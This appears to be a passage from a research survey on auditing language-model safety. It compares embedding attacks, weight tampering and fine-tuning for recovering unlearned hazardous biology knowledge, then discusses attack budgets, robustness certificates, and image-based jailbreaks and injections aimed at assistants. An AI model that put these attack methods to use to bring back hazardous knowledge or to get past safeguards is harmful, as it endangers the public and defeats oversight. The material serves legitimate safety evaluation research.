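The third reply is that embedding attacks can reveal weaknesses that text-based tests miss. Che and colleagues compare testing with such attacks to designing a building for loads several times heavier than it will carry. Since no search can try every prompt, an auditor who also perturbs embeddings or changes weights may find behaviour that a future text attack could trigger.

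Che and colleagues tested this idea on 65 versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters that had been trained, mostly by the researchers themselves, to forget hazardous biology. They measured how much of this knowledge returned under five text attacks and six kinds of tampering. Versions more vulnerable to embedding attacks also tended to be more vulnerable to text attacks. Fine-tuning generally recovered more knowledge than the best text attack, so they recommend it as a cautious estimate of what unknown text attacks might achieve.

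This supports using tampering as an audit, but favours fine-tuning over embeddings when the aim is a cautious estimate. The correlation may not hold for other models, because all 65 models came from the same original model and 64 of them were successive stages of just eight training runs.

The two kinds of test can give very different results. The version with the best balance of forgetting and usefulness answered 26% of the biology questions correctly, about the same as guessing. The best text attack raised this to 28% and the best tampering attack to 66%, close to the original model's 70%. For an open-weight release, 66% is the relevant figure. For a closed model that only takes text, that figure shows that the knowledge is still there, but not that any prompt can reach it. An auditor who treats the two tests as equivalent would reject some models that are safe as deployed.

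A good result in such an audit can also be misleading, because a model that can barely answer anything will reveal little hazardous knowledge. One method kept the score at 36% even under the best tampering attack, but the resulting model struggled to write fluently. Its conversation score was 0.12, compared with 0.78 for the original.

Auditors also have to rule out that the attack supplied the answer, so Che and colleagues used only universal attacks. Fine-tuning carries a similar risk, because training on biology papers could teach a model facts it had forgotten or never known. Embedding attacks avoid this second risk because they leave the weights unchanged.

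### Which budget fits an unbounded attacker?

A radius usually represents something the attacker has to preserve. An altered photograph must still look normal to a person, and a reworded review must keep its meaning. Someone who attacks a model on their own machine doesn't have to hide the input, so they have no reason to limit how far the vectors move. Schwinn and colleagues set no limit in 2024 because they wanted to find the worst output the model could produce.

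As in the unlearning tests, giving an attacker more freedom can make the search less successful. With more vectors, the success rate of the universal attack on Vicuna fell from 87.1% to 71.2% on the requests used to optimise it. Vectors from the end of the search also worked less well than earlier ones. These results don't justify assuming a smaller attack budget in a safety claim, because an attacker can try several settings and keep whichever works best.

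If an attack with an unlimited budget succeeds on every model, though, it can't show which is more robust. An auditor could instead record the size of the smallest perturbation that succeeds. Schwinn and colleagues suggest studying whether this size is related to robustness but didn't do so themselves. The comparison would be fairest between versions of one model that share an embedding matrix, since distances in different models have different scales. A larger size would mean that the model tolerates more perturbation, but an unbounded attacker would still succeed.

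For the same reason, a certificate at a small radius doesn't help against this attacker. If a proof covers perturbations up to length 0.1 but one of length 0.3 works, the attacker can use the longer one just as easily. The certified radii for transformers described earlier are usually too small to reach even the nearest other token, while the attacker can go far beyond it.

A certificate that no possible vector makes a model write a short harmful text would almost certainly be false, since an unrestricted vector can make a model write even random characters. Certificates based on random noise also apply only to a model that runs with that noise, and someone running their own copy can leave it out. If they fine-tune the copy, a certificate for the original weights no longer applies.

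A certificate for a small radius is useful when the system receiving the vectors enforces that radius. Suppose a server accepts vectors only if each lies within 0.002 of a token embedding, to allow for rounding errors. In BERT-tiny, the two closest token embeddings are 0.030 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, so each accepted vector would match exactly one token. A sound certificate at radius 0.002 for a given text would then show that no permitted change to its vectors could change the result. The server could achieve the same without a certificate by replacing each vector with the nearest token embedding, but an attacker could still submit hostile text.

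The right limit on changes to an image depends on who else sees it. A user who wants to jailbreak a chatbot can upload any image, even one that looks like static, so a limit on pixel changes doesn't restrict them. A limit makes sense if the attacker posts an altered photograph online for another person's assistant to read and needs that person not to notice anything odd. A certificate for small changes to an image protects against this attacker, provided its radius covers the changes that a person would overlook.
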